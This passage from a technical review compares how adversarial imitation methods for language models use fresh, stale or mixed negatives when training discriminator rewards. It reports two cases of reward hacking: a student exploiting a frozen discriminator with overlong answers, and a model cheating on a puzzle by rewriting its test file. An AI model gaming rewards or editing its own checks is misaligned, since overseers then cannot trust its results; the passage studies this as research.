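*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) treats text generation as a contextual bandit, a one-step task in which the model sees a prompt and gives a response. There is no environment to query, and the demonstrator and the policy answer the same prompts, so they differ only in their answers. For a discriminator that compares two answers to one prompt, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive the optimal reward:

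r*(x,y) = log(pE(y|x)/q(y|x)) + c(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, pE is the demonstrator's distribution, q is the distribution of the negatives, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. This is the usual log ratio without the part that depends on how often a policy visits each state. It still changes whenever q does, so the moving-target problem also arises with language models.

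The training experiments below all update the policy with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They use only fresh answers for this and give old ones, if any, to the discriminator, as the original AIRL did. The reason to keep old answers is therefore to improve the reward, since they don't reduce the sampling that the policy needs, which takes a lot of compute. In one study, a training step on maths problems took 330 seconds on at least 16 H100 processors.

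A language model also starts with a much better policy than a robot that moves at random, and some of these methods first fine-tune it on the demonstrations. A new model trained on the finished reward would probably start from the same checkpoint, so its first answers would resemble the first answers of the original run. Anyone who keeps that checkpoint can sample such answers again instead of storing them in a buffer.

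### Stale negatives alone

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5-Chat, with access to its text but not its probabilities. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a discriminator to score the teacher's answer above the student's. Throughout training, the discriminator's negative examples all come from the student's newest answers.

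One experiment compared GAD with a reward trained in advance. In the comparison run, a student was fine-tuned on the teacher's answers for one epoch, then frozen while a discriminator trained on its outputs for two epochs. The discriminator was then frozen, and the student trained on its scores. After about 300 steps the student was exploiting the reward, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. GAD showed no such exploitation in about 1,600 adversarial steps.

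The result doesn't count against replay buffers, even though Ye and colleagues call the frozen discriminator "off-policy". Its negatives all came from one early student and went stale as the student changed. The discriminator was never trained on the overlong answers as negatives, whereas a buffer that mixes old and fresh answers would have included them as soon as they appeared. The comparison also can't separate the effect of stale negatives from that of freezing the discriminator. It is good evidence that a reward needs to be updated as the policy changes, but it doesn't show whether fresh negatives work better alone or mixed with old ones.

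Opinions also differ on how stable GAD is. *SODA* (2026) says that GAD training is severely unstable, and proposes a method that uses less compute and does not sample continuously from the student.

### Fresh negatives compared with a mixture

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, had more trouble with fresh negatives alone. Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question. The critic reads an expert's answer and a policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. Half of the critic's pairs use policy answers from the current batch, and half use policy answers from a buffer of all past ones. Cai and colleagues added the buffer because the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic. Game theory predicts this kind of cycling when players respond only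 to each other's latest move.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO solved 41.3% of the maths problems in the DeepMath test set. Without the buffer it solved 35.4%, about the same as a model fine-tuned directly on the expert answers (35.7%). Removing the buffer reduced performance more than any of the other four changes tested, which included removing the critic's reasoning.

Without the buffer, the critic's reward oscillated severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually defaulted to declaring ties. The scoring rule helps explain this. The critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie had a higher expected reward than a guess whenever the critic was less than 55% sure. Once every comparison is a tie, all the policy's answers receive the same reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. GAD's discriminator has no tie option and doesn't share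 weights with the policy, which may be why GAD could train for longer on fresh negatives.

The margins of error on these accuracies, about two points either way, come from resampling the test questions, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Even with the buffer, the rewards of both roles still oscillated on poetry writing, although the poems improved overall.

Ma and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, training both standard GAD and a version that replaced half of each discriminator batch with old comparisons. Each comparison consisted of a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, saw the data in the same order, and made the same number of discriminator updates on batches of the same size. The researchers repeated this with three seeds for each of two student models.

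Three other language models judged the final students' answers against reference answers, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. The table gives averages over four sets of test prompts.

| Student | Judge | Before training | Fresh negatives | Half fresh, half old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
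| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The mixture did better than fresh negatives for every student and judge on all four sets of prompts. Ma and colleagues point out that these 24 comparisons are not independent tests, because they share prompts and answers. The average gain is only one to two points, but that is large relative to the 0.6 to 2.7 points by which adversarial training with fresh negatives improved the Qwen student.

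The old negatives in this experiment were fairly recent. The pool held 4,096 comparisons, enough for the last 16 steps of a 748-step run, which is similar to AIRL's window of 20 iterations. By the end, it contained nothing from the early student, so examples of the early student's mistakes can't explain the gain late in training. A steadier discriminator is a more likely explanation, with some evidence to support it. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh comparisons fell below 50% six times without the pool and once with it. However, such dips were rare in both versions, and each discriminator was scoring a different student.

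The pool also reuses prompts and teacher answers from earlier steps, so old student answers may not be the whole cause. Pairing those prompts with answers from the current student would show how much the age of the student answers matters.

Ma and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that mixing in old negatives can make the reward more accurate for the current student, which would explain the gain. Old negatives bias the reward, but they can make it less sensitive to chance differences between batches. Mixing reduces the average squared error if the variance falls by more than the square of the bias. The proof assumes that the variance falls by enough, so it can't be used to predict when mixing will help.

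Their example has two possible answers, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student 20%. With fresh negatives, the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by log 16, or 2.77. If recent students gave each answer half the time, an equal mixture of old and fresh negatives reduces the gap to 2.01. The mixed reward reacts less to the latest student but still ranks A above B. But with only two answers, this would hardly change the policy update, because the GRPO variant they use divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. Mixing affects the policy only if it changes the order of the answers or the relative spacing between several of them.

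### Other mixtures of old and new answers

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines an automatic check, such as a program's unit tests, with a discriminator trained on demonstrations. An answer that fails the check gets zero reward, and one that passes gets the discriminator's probability that it is a demonstration. Half of the discriminator's negative examples are recent passing answers, and the other half are a roughly uniform random sample of all passing answers since training began. If the pass rate stayed constant, the first tenth of training would still supply about 5% of the negatives at the end. This is well above the 0.7% that the three-region example required, but these early samples don't include failed answers. The automatic check has to rule those out, and its results don't depend on the current policy.

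One of their tasks is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can cheat by rewriting the file that tests its answer. Cheating increased around step 30, then quickly fell to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as a sign that the model had produced the answer. The random sample would have kept some examples of cheating after the policy stopped, which may have prevented it from returning. But they did no run without the old answers, so the effect of including them is unknown.

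Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed which samples count as negatives. In their method, R-AIRL, the policy's reasoning is a negative if its final answer disagrees with the expert's, and a positive, like the expert's own reasoning, if the answers agree. The other negatives are expert solutions that the researchers corrupted, for example by altering a number. Despite R-AIRL's name, its discriminator is an ordinary classifier without AIRL's log π term.

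These labels should make the target move less. R-AIRL's discriminator has to separate sound reasoning from corrupted reasoning, so unlike GAIL's, it still has something to learn once the policy matches the expert. The accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 31% to 56% when the labels accounted for agreement with the expert's answer. Fanconi and colleagues also sample the discriminator's training data from a buffer of the 50 most recent batches, but they report no run without the buffer.

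The studies differ in how far back their negatives go and whether they include a comparison with fresh negatives alone:

| Source | Negatives | How far back they go | Comparison with fresh negatives alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Stale only | One early student | Worse, but the discriminator was also frozen |
| Cai and colleagues | Half fresh, half old | Start of training | 5.9 points better on maths |
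| Ma and colleagues | Half fresh, half old | 16 steps | 1.0 to 2.0 points better on average |
| Damani and colleagues | Half recent, half from the full history | Start of training | None |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Recent batches and corrupted expert solutions | 50 batches | None |

### Reusing the finished reward

None of these studies trains a new model on the final discriminator. The retraining test in *IR³* used language models but didn't vary the age of the negatives.

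Two of the studies use the finished reward to choose between sampled answers. Cai and colleagues had RARO's critic run a knockout tournament between 16 answers from the policy. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on DeepMath from 41.6% to 53.6%. Every pair the critic saw in training had included an expert's answer, so the gain indicates that some of what it learned also applied to pairs of policy answers.

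Fanconi and colleagues come closer to testing policy dependence. They took rewards trained alongside a Llama or another Qwen model and used them to choose among 16 answers from a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations of reward and test task, by between 1.9 and 13.0 percentage points. The rewards were therefore informative about a model they had not been trained against. This may not be due to the buffer, since R-AIRL's labels also reward correct answers directly.

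A reward could work well for choosing between sampled answers and still fail as a training target, because choosing is a much easier test. Picking one of 16 answers can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, whereas hundreds of training steps can turn a very rare answer into the usual one. The student trained on Ye and colleagues' frozen discriminator took about 300 steps to exploit it.

These rewards also seem to change considerably during training. Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different steps. Ma and colleagues used their two final discriminators to score 1,024 answers from the checkpoint at which adversarial training had started. The discriminators' rankings of answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.80, so old negatives had changed the reward for early behaviour, though not drastically. The correlation measures only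 agreement, and both discriminators could be wrong. Independent ratings of the same answers would show which discriminator still judged the early student more accurately. Training a new student from that checkpoint on each frozen discriminator would show which reward was more reusable.
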